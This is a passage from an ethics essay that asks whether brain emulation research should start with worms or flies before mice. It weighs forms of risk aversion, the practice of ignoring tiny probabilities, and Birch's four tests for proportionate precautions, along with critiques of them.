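A certain loss of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected value, but many people don't treat them as equivalent. In a commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between competing forms of risk aversion, because they lead to different policies. For example, they lead to different choices between flies and mice.

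Suppose emulating flies first is certain to prevent 1,000 units of suffering in mice. There is a 10 per cent chance that fly models can suffer, and if they can, the fly stage adds 5,000 units. The expected addition is 500 units, so emulating flies first reduces expected suffering. Someone who especially wants to avoid causing large harms for certain has an even stronger reason to start with flies, since skipping them guarantees the extra 1,000 units. But someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome will start with mice, because the fly stage has a 10 per cent chance of increasing total suffering by 4,000 units.

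Both attitudes are reasonable in everyday life. People buy insurance to avoid the worst outcome, and they think knowingly injuring someone is worse than imposing a small risk on many people. Whether risk aversion supports ascending order therefore depends on which risk a person wants to avoid.

#### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

With enough runs, almost any possibility can dominate the sum. A trillion worm runs would outweigh a million mouse runs even if each worm run counted for only a hundred-thousandth as much as a mouse run. Some people respond by ignoring probabilities below a certain level. This usually favours ascending order, because the simplest animals fall below that level first.

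Suppose an emulation has a 1 per cent chance of being sentient if the animal it copies is. With Duffy's averages, the chance that an emulation is sentient is about 0.07 per cent for the worm, 0.45 per cent for the fly and, using her figure for pigs, 0.9 per cent for a mouse. Someone who ignores anything below 0.1 per cent can disregard the worm emulation, however many times it runs, but not the fly emulation. Someone who ignores anything below 1 per cent has to disregard all three, so only the living animals matter.

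The cut-off below which a probability is ignored is arbitrary, and a small change in it can change the answer a lot. Ignoring small probabilities is also a poor policy when people repeat a risk, such as driving without a seat belt every day, because the chance of harm accumulates. Fly emulations differ because the main uncertainty, whether flies can suffer, is the same for every run. If flies can't suffer, a million runs are no riskier than one. Even so, a 45 per cent chance that flies are sentient is not tiny, so this objection is a much better reason for disregarding possible suffering in worms than in flies.

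#### Proportionate precautions

Birch's framework avoids adding up suffering across species. As quoted in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's review, it calls decisions that risk suffering in a sentience candidate reckless or negligent if nobody considers which precautions would be proportionate. Birch sets four tests for a precaution, which he first applied to the closing of borders and schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ascending order can be treated as a precaution against suffering in emulated mice:

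- **Permissibility in principle.** The precaution must not be wrong in itself. Using flies to protect mice would fail if flies had rights of the kind described above.
- **Adequacy.** It must reduce the risk enough. Ascending order does nothing for an accurate mouse model in a painful experiment, so it is inadequate by itself.
- **Reasonable necessity.** It must not impose more burdens than it needs to. Testing small circuits separately, or limiting the number of runs, might prevent many of the same errors without a whole fly.
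- **Consistency.** It must fit how people treat similar risks. A laboratory that protects emulated mice because they might suffer can't treat emulated flies as disposable, since Birch considers insects sentience candidates too.

The tests favour starting with worms, which Birch classes only as an investigation priority. They don't clearly favour flies or fish before mice, and they require safeguards at every stage in either order. Birch wants the public to make the final judgement. *Summary of the Framework and Proposals*, from *The Edge of Sentience*, suggests a citizens' panel that would revisit its decisions as the evidence changed.

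Adenitire objects that Birch's search for agreement between very different ethical views could produce only minimal protection for animals, because some of those views deny that animals have any moral status. Similarly, a panel could approve ascending order because people who care nothing about flies and people who care a little could both accept it. Their agreement would be little evidence of whether the benefits of the fly stage outweighed the harm to the flies.
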